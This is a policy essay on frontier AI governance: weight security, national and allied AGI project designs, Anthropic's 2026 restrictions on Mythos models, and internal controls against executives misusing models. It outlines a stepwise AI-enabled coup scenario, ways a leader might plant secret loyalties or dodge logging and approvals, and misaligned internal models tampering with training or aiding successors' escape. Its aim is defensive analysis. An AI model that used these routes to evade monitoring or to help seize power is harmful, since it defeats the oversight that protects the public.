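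The clause is only a recommendation, and Anthropic leaves open what would make a regime credible. It suggests that third parties should judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and that countries should harmonise their standards. Without an outside check, "credible" could just mean that the companies trusted one another.

### Making a central project hard to capture

A government that merges the projects could still limit what the merged project may do. Hadshar and Davidson suggest restricting it to initial training and safety testing, and requiring it to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell them to the public. The project would then do the expensive and dangerous part of the work without controlling the products that everyone used.

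Hastings-Woodhouse proposes more safeguards for a project run by the US government. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block new training runs or wider permissions for AI systems. Auditors would check how managers handled risks, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. The project would also plan for specific emergencies, including theft of the weights and a power grab by its own people.

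Employees would have a formal way to dissent anonymously, through a representative. Urgent warnings would go to leaders through something like CRITIC, an American intelligence system. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one.

These measures are aimed mostly at accidents and bad decisions, and would do less against a president who wanted to misuse the project. A fast warning wouldn't help, for example, if it went to that president. The board could help if the president couldn't replace its members at will and someone outside the project could tell whether staff had obeyed it.

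### Sharing the project among countries

Another way to limit a president is to make other governments co-owners. Belfield proposes a partnership of the United States, allied democracies and leading companies, and compares it with a private project and a purely national one. In the table, 1 is the best rank and 3 the worst.

| Property | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
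| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to start a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These ranks are Belfield's judgements, not measurements, but they show the trade-off clearly. The national project ranks first only on security, and it ranks last on resistance to misuse. Belfield models the allied project on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies shared the costs and got different levels of access to the technology. The F-35's plans were stolen, which somewhat weakens the programme as a precedent for a secure project.

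Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* has a more detailed plan, modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban the largest training runs outside the project. The proposal supports this monopoly partly because it would make weights easier to secure and give the project time to slow down.

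The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need the support of two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders. Limits on the AI's instructions, for example to stop it from serving a single person or country, would need the same approval.

Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and one method the proposal mentions is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose any six of the nine founders should be able to unlock the weights. They hide the encryption key in a random curve that takes exactly six points to determine, and give each founder one point. Any six founders can reconstruct the curve and read off the key, while five learn nothing about it.

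This would help against a thief who broke into one country's systems. It would be a weaker check on the United States, because the project must unlock the weights to run the model, and half of its computing power would be on American soil. American officials might be able to keep an unlocked copy unless the hardware prevented it. The plan therefore also gives the leaders of every founding member a switch that can shut down the data centres, though its author thinks the United States might not accept that.

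Countries left out of a single government-backed project might try to steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack data centres. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) therefore recommends giving them major benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. If the first AGI project might become powerful enough to act as a world government, the paper supports a government-led project run by several democracies under a temporary agreement. A company is less likely to become that powerful, because its own government can step in first.

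Some of Forethought's work leans towards a monopoly, while Hadshar and Davidson lean against one. Much of the difference comes from how fast they expect AI to improve and what they think the alternative to a monopoly is. Control by nine governments is better than control by one person if one project is bound to end up far ahead, but a monopoly gives up a useful check if several companies can stay close together. The Intelsat plan's author has since become more hesitant about it, partly because a less dramatic acceleration now seems more likely.

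### What the US government has done

The American government built closer ties with frontier developers in 2026 but didn't merge them. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may offer the government a preview of up to 30 days. The section of the order containing these provisions can't be used to create a mandatory licence for new models.

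The order mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft as a goal, but doesn't make any agency responsible for guarding developers' weights. Its security measures mostly concern government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities. If early government access involved handing over weights, it could create another place to steal them from. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) listed the handling of weights among the unsettled questions.

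Participation is voluntary, but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the order sets up a lot of administrative machinery around the NSA. A later administration could make the tests compulsory without creating them from scratch. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (August 2026) reported that officials and companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers had criticised the administration's "ad-hoc" approach.

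In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists the vice president and the Treasury secretary among its members. By the middle of the month, the task force was working to a 120-day deadline and had told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton also oversees the intelligence community, and companies would need its help to reach SL5, so the task force would be well placed to offer protection to several developers or to argue for merging them.

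The closest thing to a central project is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created in November 2025. In *Genesis Mission*, Luxton (2025) describes it as a government-backed AI platform that combines scientific data, supercomputers and the national laboratories' research assets. People have compared it with the Manhattan Project, but it works alongside private developers and hasn't replaced them. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argues that such nuclear comparisons are misguiding AI policy.

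The government might also take a stake in AI companies, as Buntz (2026) suggested in June in *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state management or ownership, and notes that people have demanded it for every major new technology in the name of safety or security. Ackerman (2026) argues for nationalisation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, and worries less about foreign thieves than about the oligarchs who own the companies. Nationalisation would take the models away from those owners, but it would also give one president authority over all the models unless Congress set up strong independent controls.

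## What happened when the strongest models of 2026 were withheld or restricted?

Anthropic kept using its strongest models internally in 2026 while most outsiders had no access to them. In the spring it offered Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with exceptional hacking skills, only to selected customers and partners. In June a US export order led it to switch off two models for customers everywhere. In the autumn it paused some releases while it improved its safeguards. Apart from the June shutdown, these restrictions were Anthropic's own decisions. It gave weight security as a reason for only one step, a delay in training its next model, which kept that model from its own staff as well.

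### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Mythos Preview in early April and said it was too dangerous to release publicly, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. The danger was that people could use it for hacking. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for more than 25 years in an operating system known for its security. Such flaws are especially useful to attackers because nobody has written patches for them.

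According to *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post about the launch, only Anthropic's staff and a small set of customers could use the model at first. Anthropic then gave access to the partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for repairing important software before attackers had similar AI. The partners included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic chose them by its own criteria, favouring organisations that run widely used infrastructure. They were given the model for defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws in their own systems.

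Anthropic says in its risk report on Mythos Preview that its staff were already using the model heavily for coding, generating data and other tasks in which it acts on its own.

The Next Web reports that Anthropic widened access on 9 June by releasing Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The public got much of the model's general ability about two months after the launch, but not the hacking skills that had worried Anthropic. In October, Amodei said the company had held Mythos back for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*). To reach four months, he must have started counting before the April launch or stopped after Fable 5 came out.

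Anthropic probably didn't have these hacking skills to itself for all that time, given the similar jump that AISI found in GPT-5.5.

### Time to patch

The best argument for restricting Mythos Preview is that the restriction gave defenders a head start. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April, attackers could have started looking for flaws on the same day as defenders. Defenders need extra time because they have to find a flaw, write a patch and persuade millions of people to install it, while an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw.

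The benefits also reached far beyond the partners. When Apple repairs a flaw in its operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. But a water company that runs its pumps on old, custom-built software gains nothing from Apple's update. It would have needed access to the model, or help from someone who had it.

Anthropic itself expected the head start to be too short, saying that defending the world's infrastructure might take years while AI would advance substantially within months. Suppose the repairs take two years at a steady pace and open-weight models match Mythos Preview after seven months, the top of AISI's July range. Defenders would have done about 29% of the work before anyone could download a model with the same skills. But they would presumably fix the worst flaws first, so they might have removed much more than 29% of the danger.

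### One company as the judge

The post on AI-enabled coups applies Forethought's work to Mythos Preview. It grants that Anthropic was behaving responsibly and that Glasswing set a useful precedent, but objects that a private company was deciding, without agreed rules, which infrastructure mattered enough to protect and whom to trust with a dangerous tool. The next company to make such a leap would face the same decisions and might make them less well.

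The post also describes a way to seize power that needs less than most of Forethought's scenarios:

1. A small group gets early access to a model with advanced hacking skills.
2. It uses the model to find weaknesses in politically important systems.
3. It times an attack to coincide with a disputed election, a constitutional crisis or a fight over succession.
4. The disruption leaves institutions confused and the public distrustful.
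5. The group's allies in politics, the bureaucracy or the security services claim authority.

According to the post, Mythos makes the first three steps more plausible because fewer people, with less technical skill, could carry out the attack. The last two still depend on having allies whom soldiers and officials will obey, and a hacking model doesn't provide them. Mythos seems to have made sabotage during a crisis easier, but it is much less clear that it made a successful coup more likely.

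Glasswing made access less exclusive than keeping the model entirely in-house would have. Google and Amazon are powerful companies with excellent security engineers, and Google is also one of Anthropic's main competitors. Once they had used the model, Anthropic was no longer the only organisation that knew what it could do. But the partners were mostly large companies, and the post doesn't mention any opposition party, court or newspaper among them.

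One reader replied that restricting a model becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. While only a few people can find certain software flaws, those flaws become more valuable, and so does control of the company that owns the model. A government or a group of plotters would have more reason to pressure or infiltrate the company. The reader compared the restriction with Google's Project Zero, a team that finds flaws in other companies' software and normally gives them 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. A similar deadline for models would limit how long access stayed exclusive. It would be harder to set, though, because a hacking model can keep finding new flaws in any software it's pointed at, while a single flaw does little harm once people have installed the patch.

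The same reader asked whether anyone was making sure partners reported the flaws they found. An engineer at a partner company, or at Anthropic, could keep a valuable flaw secret and sell it. Good weight security wouldn't prevent this, because the engineer would take only a description of the flaw, which might fit on one page.

Anthropic didn't reply beneath the post. In his October defence, Amodei pointed out that the company had held Mythos back and turned away firms controlled by China. Those are reasons to trust Anthropic's judgement, but the post had already accepted that Anthropic meant well. It objected that nobody else had a say.

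### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. *Sovereign by necessity?* explains that the US Department of Commerce had issued an export control directive requiring the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled the models for everyone, including American customers.

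Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and their contracts gave them no remedy. The apparent reason for the order was the risk of cyberattacks, particularly the ability to find critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. This reason applies more to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5, which already blocked high-risk hacking requests, though officials may have doubted that those blocks would hold. Semafor reports that Anthropic publicly disagreed with the decision and that the White House didn't immediately respond to questions.

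Access came back in stages. In June, the Commerce Department authorised release to certain trusted partners, according to a note by the law firm Mayer Brown cited in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Spending data cited in a Chinese news article, *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), show that American businesses were paying for Fable 5 by mid-August. In December, Anthropic was listing newer versions of both models as publicly available.

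The suspension didn't end Anthropic's own use of the models. Its August risk report, covering the period up to 15 July, describes Mythos 5 as heavily used inside the company. Engineers may have stopped using it for a few days in June, but they still relied on a model that the company had withdrawn from its customers.

Unlike Glasswing's exclusivity, Anthropic didn't want this one, and it lost sales as a result. The US government showed that it could decide within days who was allowed to use a leading model, without having the weights or owning the company.

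### What the suspension meant for other countries

*Sovereign by necessity?* argues that access to the best models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that the June order demonstrated a dependence that had been theoretical. Even a US ally that relies on American models to find flaws in its power grid can lose access to those models when officials in Washington change their minds.

Most countries can't realistically respond by building a rival model. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, and the cost of staying at the frontier multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. A project that costs $1 billion this year would cost $8 billion in three years at the lower rate and about $43 billion at the higher rate.

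The paper recommends cheaper protections instead. Governments could negotiate guaranteed access, run models in their own data centres, pool resources with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a reserve.

The reserve isn't as good as the original, though. In July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which came out about five weeks after the suspension. In one test, models had to build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The other test was a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network.

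| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws that led to running any code the attacker chose | 0 of 41 | About 20 of 41 |
| Average steps completed in the simulated break-in | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete break-ins in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. A paying customer would get less help with those safeguards on, so the table overstates what a foreign customer loses when a closed model becomes unavailable. It is closer to a measure of the lead that Anthropic and a few trusted testers had over anyone using the best downloadable model.

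The immediate harm from losing access was probably small. *Sovereign by necessity?* acknowledges that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as default passwords and missing updates, which an organisation can fix without a frontier model. The dependence will matter more if attackers start using AI to find flaws that defenders can find first only with equally good AI. American officials were also considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models that summer, so a country's reserve could come under political pressure too.

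### Models kept for internal use

Anthropic published its August risk report on 14 August. According to SiliconANGLE, the report revealed two unreleased successors to Mythos 5, called Model 1 and the more capable Model 2. Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, data generation and autonomous tasks. Anthropic had no plans to release it.

吕 gives the most detailed public comparison. On CoBench, a set of 449 real problems from Anthropic's research and engineering, Model 2 scored 62.8%, Mythos Preview 54.8% and Mythos 5 50.3%. Model 2 therefore solved about 56 more problems than Mythos 5, if Mythos 5 is counted as the best model Anthropic had offered outsiders by then. Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff completely would score at least 85%, well above Model 2's score.

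Mythos 5 scored 4.5 points lower than its predecessor on this test, although a broader index ranked it higher, and a gap that small could easily be chance on a test of this size. Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is harder to attribute to chance. On the broader index, however, Model 2 led by only about 1.5 points, with a wide margin of error, and Anthropic said the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

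Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). This is reasonable, since a company may learn from an experiment and put the improvements into a later product. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, so whatever advantage Model 2 gave its staff may have lasted only a few months. But heavy use is more than an experiment, and customers couldn't buy the same help.

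The report also showed that Anthropic didn't fully control who had unfiltered access. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the filters that stop models from giving dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors, across 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious disclosure in the report. The setting also turned off the logs that might have revealed the mistake. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

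The filters were off for far more people than Anthropic had intended, which makes it harder to trust a company's claim that only a few trusted insiders have unfiltered access to a model. Protections against weight theft wouldn't have caught the mistake, because the contractors were authorised users and nobody was copying weights.

Outsiders could check the report only in limited ways. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the section on misaligned models using only the report's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Still, without the report, the public might not have known that Model 2 existed.

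### The delays of autumn 2026

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) makes clear that the delay applied to training and that Anthropic hadn't announced a launch date for the model, though some headlines described a six-week delay to a release. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve the security of the company's weights and alignment, meaning that the model does what people intend. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if progress by January was too slow.

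Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) also reports that Anthropic had recently paused general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters weren't good enough. It had also limited staff use of one frontier model while it tested the model and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) adds that Anthropic would try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help develop others.

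| Step | Who has to wait | Effect on the gap between Anthropic and the public |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts at least six weeks late | Everyone, including Anthropic's staff | Delays the point at which staff have a much stronger model |
| Pause in general release | Customers | Widens it |
| Limits on internal use of one model | Staff | Narrows it |
| 14 days before a new model helps with capabilities research | Anthropic's researchers | Narrows it slightly |

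Internal use therefore continued, with more limits than before. Anthropic also carried on with smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to make up for some of the lost time, "but far from all" of it.

Losing six weeks matters if the companies are close together. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it if the delay lasted the full six weeks and its rivals kept going. Investors didn't seem alarmed, since Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day, though other news may also have affected the price.

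### Too dangerous for customers but not for staff?

Some people at the leading companies would go much further than a temporary pause. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published six days before Amodei's essay, draws on more than two dozen sources. They said both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released, and that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. One idea is to sell products made with the models in fields such as mathematics and science, without giving customers the models themselves.

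An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Everyone can read the proof and build on it, but only people inside the company could choose the model's next problem. If companies handled medicine, engineering and cyber defence the same way, the public might get many of the benefits of advanced AI while having very little influence over its use.

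In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, argues that if a company can't trust a model with the public, it shouldn't trust the model to build its successor. A misaligned model inside the company might tamper with training data or leave openings for later models to escape. Patel would therefore forbid developers to use a model to build its successor until it had been public for at least 90 days. Patel also expects the gap between internal and public models to grow, because preparing a release takes effort that the company could put into research, and a large enough lead could be worth more than immediate sales.

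Patel is right that keeping a model inside the company doesn't remove the danger the model itself poses. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the claim that misaligned models are less likely to cause a catastrophe through external use than through internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Patel goes too far in treating the problems of public release as part of the problem of safe internal use. A public model has to withstand millions of strangers, some of whom will try thousands of ways to get help with a weapon. A company's staff are a much smaller group, which it can vet and monitor. The company could honestly conclude that a model was well behaved but too easy for outsiders to misuse. Anthropic cited this kind of problem as the reason for its pause in the autumn. That would justify withholding the model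 for a time, but not letting staff use it without checks.

### How much came from weight security?

We can separate the causes by changing one of them and asking who would have had access. The table shows two hypothetical cases. In the first, the weights are just as secure but nobody restricts use of the model. In the second, the restrictions stay in place but the weights are easy to steal.

| Episode | Secure weights, no restriction on use | Same restriction, weak security |
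|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Any customer could have used its hacking skills through Anthropic's servers | A few states or gangs might have had it too |
| June suspension | Foreign and American customers would have kept Fable 5 | A thief could have ignored the order, but hospitals and businesses would still have lost access |
| Model 2 | Customers could have had the same help as Anthropic's engineers | A thief might have had it too |

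The restrictions therefore explain why ordinary customers lacked these models, while security helped determine whether hostile states and criminals lacked them too.

Security was still necessary for the restrictions to work. Glasswing would have given defenders little head start if attackers had stolen Mythos Preview in its first week. The June order could take effect quickly partly because customers were using copies on servers that Anthropic controlled. Anthropic had that control because it had chosen not to publish the weights, not because of a high RAND security level.

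The delay in pretraining is the clearest case of weight security changing what a developer did. Anthropic wanted better protection before it trained a stronger model, and nobody could use that model while Anthropic waited. When training starts, the security improvements will protect the model whether Anthropic sells it to the public or keeps it for a few hundred of its own researchers.

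## Who can stop a developer's own leaders from misusing a secured model?

Colleagues can stop a leader from misusing a model if no one person can copy or alter it. Outsiders can help if they have the right to see what happens inside the company. Both checks are still weak. Anthropic recommends controls on chief executives but hasn't committed to them, and American state laws mostly require developers to publish and follow their own rules.

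### Security that covers the people in charge

Weight security can make power less concentrated if it applies to a company's leaders as well, because a leader then needs other people's help to do anything unusual with the weights. The table lists measures that Forethought proposes to stop an executive from secretly using a model without guardrails, or from planting a secret loyalty in a model that an army or a government will later rely on.

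| Measure | What it makes harder | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Access to guardrail-free models only through a service that logs and monitors use | Secret use | Misuse that looks like ordinary work |
| Approval by several people | One person acting alone | Approvers who all obey the same boss |
| Separate teams for each stage of development | Planting a loyalty without accomplices | A conspiracy across teams |
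| Review of all development code by more than one person | Hidden changes to training | Changes the reviewers don't understand |
| Fingerprints of the weights, kept in several safe places | Tampering after training | Copying, or loyalties planted during training |

A single session may reveal little about what a user is planning, because lobbying is legal and people look for software flaws to repair them as well as to attack. Forethought therefore wants reviewers to look for patterns across many sessions and compare them with the user's job. For example, spending a week looking for flaws in voting machines would be unusual for a security engineer at an AI company, and much more unusual for its chief executive.

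A fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the full set of weights using a standard formula. Changing even one weight gives a completely different string, and with a good formula nobody can find other weights that produce the same string as the originals. Staff record the string as soon as training ends and recalculate it later to check that the weights haven't changed. An administrator who keeps the only record can alter the model and replace the string, so Forethought wants copies in several places.

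A fingerprint can't reveal a loyalty that was already in the model when training ended. Forethought recommends that independent specialists audit the model for such loyalties, with access to its internal workings, its training data and the history of changes to its training code. If a company won't give outsiders that much access, its own staff could do the deeper audit while outsiders do a more limited one.

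The simplest way to control guardrail-free models is not to make any, but a company that allows normal research can't completely rule them out. Researchers often retrain models, and any retraining might produce a model that ignores its original rules. Forethought says this problem needs more work.

### When the chief executive asks for a private copy

Suppose a chief executive asks for an unmonitored copy of her company's best model, without guardrails. She says she is preparing a confidential takeover bid and that a rival's lawyers could later demand the logs.

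If the company has no version of the model without guardrails, someone has to make one. That takes a training run, which uses chips and leaves records, and a second engineer has to review the code. If such a version already exists and a leader asks for a copy, staff can offer her an account on the monitored service instead. The account would give her all the help she needs with a takeover bid, so she would have to explain why she still wanted a copy.

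A leader at the developer could order an engineer to turn off logging for her account. The engineer would have to change the service's code, and a reviewer could refuse to approve the change. If the reviewer gave in, the code's history would still show who made the change, who approved it and when.

A leader who wants to misuse a model could ask for its weights. Suppose moving them requires approval from any two of five people. If one refuses, she can ask the others, so she needs only the two most compliant. Requiring four approvals would be much harder to bypass, but legitimate work that involves moving the weights would stop whenever two of the five were away. Her request would leave a record under either rule.

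If a leader gets a copy of the model, retrains it to be loyal to her and tries to substitute it for the version customers use, the altered weights won't match the recorded fingerprint, so the team that runs the service should reject them. She might have more success planting that loyalty in the next model while the company is training it. The fingerprint would then match, but she would have to get past the code reviewers, separate teams and auditors.

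Security measures help least if a leader takes a copy of the model and secretly runs it on chips she controls. Nobody at the company can log what she does after that. The company still has a record of which colleagues approved the transfer, but it helps only if someone with the power to act reads it.

If AI agents had replaced most of a developer's engineers, its chief executive might not have to persuade anyone to help her misuse a model. Forethought therefore wants developers to train their AI research models to refuse to help anyone get around security or plant loyalties in a model. It also suggests having AI systems alert independent people when somebody asks for help with a coup. A company could test these safeguards by having a team play the chief executive and try, under conditions as realistic as possible, both to get a model without guardrails and to plant a loyalty.

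### What Anthropic has committed itself to

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy recommends that, once models can automate AI research, a developer have a strong argument that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access couldn't use those models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require a policy on internal use, along with compartments, controls or monitoring strong enough to restrain the chief executive and the most privileged technical staff. Anthropic also notes that internal tools often have fewer restrictions than customer products, and that an insider might alter a model.

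The part of Anthropic's plan most relevant to insiders is the logging of its internal AI development, which it calls an "eyes on everything" state. Its AI systems would search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems, and training that departs from Claude's published constitution, which sets out how the model should behave. Checking for such departures could help to find a secret loyalty, since planting one would mean training the model towards something the constitution doesn't contain.

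The logging plan isn't a firm promise either. Anthropic writes that it "will" achieve it, but describes the safety goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, including this one, as "not hard commitments". It has promised to report publicly whether it meets them. The ASL-3 protections that Anthropic does promise to maintain aren't required to stop sophisticated insiders.

Anthropic has made a promise that applies if it gains a clear lead in automated research, and this promise could make the recommendation on chief executives nearly binding. Controls on Anthropic's leaders would also matter most at that point, because no rival could restrain them. But Anthropic itself would judge whether it had such a lead.

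### Who can remove the controls?

Whoever runs the controls can usually remove them. A chief executive who can't get past an approval rule may be able to rewrite it, replace the approvers or appoint a more compliant head of security.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the measures it proposes, but still expects them to reduce the risk substantially. Some, such as government oversight, aren't the leader's to remove. Others are harder to drop when they don't get in the way of work and staff understand the reasons for them. A leader may also never think seriously about seizing power unless an easy opportunity comes up. That seems right to me about ordinary temptation, but removing easy opportunities won't stop someone who is already determined.

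Many of the measures slow research down or create legal risk, which gives an executive a respectable reason to get rid of them. A company that requires three signatures for every experiment will soon make exceptions. It is more likely to keep a rule that requires them only for moving weights or turning off logs.

Anthropic's chief executive can't change its policy alone. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy's implementation, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. But everyday security settings can change without a new policy. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy departures from the practices it has described, generally in its next risk report, but these reports come out only every three to six months.

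The same two officers also have the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough, and the board and the trust normally hear about it afterwards. But both bodies have to approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its own contribution to the risk is small because of other developers' models. Williams and Freund suggest that the company could require the board's agreement before it deploys any model above a certain capability level. This would be a small burden, and it would give somebody other than the chief executive a veto.

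### Secrecy and whistleblowers

Compartments such as OpenAI's information tents protect secrets but leave fewer witnesses to abuse, as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025.

Suppose, for illustration, that each employee who knows about a project has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting serious misuse, and a 0.1% chance per year of leaking its secrets. If they all act independently, the chances for the whole group are:

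| Employees who know | At least one reports misuse | At least one leaks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 92% | 5% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 18% |

With these figures, increasing the number of people from five to 50 greatly improves the chance of catching misuse, while a further increase to 200 mostly adds leaks. Real employees don't act independently, though. If the first 20 people to notice something all decide it must be authorised, the next 20 may well think the same.

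A company can also assign people who don't have access to the weights to monitor those who do. These monitors can spot an odd transfer in the access logs but can't copy the weights themselves, so having more of them adds little risk of theft.

Anthropic promises to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and minimally redacted versions with all staff who have regular clearance. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. The board gets a quarterly update on reported breaches, including those Anthropic finds baseless. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy, staff can now also ask informally whether something might be a violation.

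The policy guarantees that at least one board member will receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer, but it has no matching guarantee for complaints about the chief executive.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, strengthens protection for employees who report AI safety violations, according to an analysis prepared for the state legislature. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, adds that the law requires large developers to let staff report dangers anonymously inside the company. An anonymous channel is less useful in a very small team, where the chief executive could easily guess who had complained.

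### What outside reviewers can see

Outside reviewers usually rely on the company for information, even though the chief executive doesn't control their promotions. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

Some redactions are reasonable. A spy could use a list of the people who can approve access to the weights to decide whom to bribe. But a company could reveal that its chief executive needs two approvals, and how many times anyone overrode that rule in the past three months, without naming the approvers. Security is a much better reason to hide how a control works than to hide whether it exists and whom it covers.

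Anthropic may redact its risk reports to comply with the law, protect intellectual property, keep the public safe or preserve people's privacy. It discloses that each redaction exists and tries to give a brief reason. Its policy makes an outside review compulsory only if both of these are true:

1. The report covers a model past the automated-research threshold.
2. The redactions leave outside readers unable to judge whether they agree with Anthropic's conclusions.

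Anthropic could heavily redact a report without a compulsory review if it judged that its models were still below the threshold. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review even in that case. Anthropic has also told investors that it might soon reach the threshold, which would make such reviews compulsory.

The review looks fairly strong on paper. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they publish their own findings, including whether they agree with the redactions. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve the choice. Williams and Freund still object that the conditions for a compulsory review are narrow. Anthropic replies that there are no well-established organisations for this work. Williams and Freund answer that promising to hire such organisations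 would help create them.

A review every few months could easily miss a chief executive who misused a model for a weekend. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company all the time, have a better chance of noticing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access much like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the access as permanent, and the evaluators had started work by November.

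Amodei compares Anthropic's evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, however, while the evaluators are there because the company invited them. Employee-level access may also reveal little if the company keeps most employees out of its most sensitive projects. To catch misuse by executives, evaluators would need to see the executives' own logs and be free to report their findings outside the company.

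Outside testers can find weaknesses that a company has missed, as METR did in October 2026 when it tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents.

### What the law requires

New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it close to California's SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. In California, the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer (DLA Piper, 2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's version refers to "internal or external parties", and that developers must also assess and manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models.

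Under these provisions, companies describe their own security practices and don't have to reach a particular RAND level. According to PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, developers in California must follow the framework they publish, and must announce and explain any material change within 30 days. So if a company's framework required its chief executive to get two approvals before copying the weights, ignoring that rule could break the law, and the company couldn't legally drop it in secret. But the company decides whether to include such a rule. Without one, a transfer that the chief executive approves may not count as "unauthorised".

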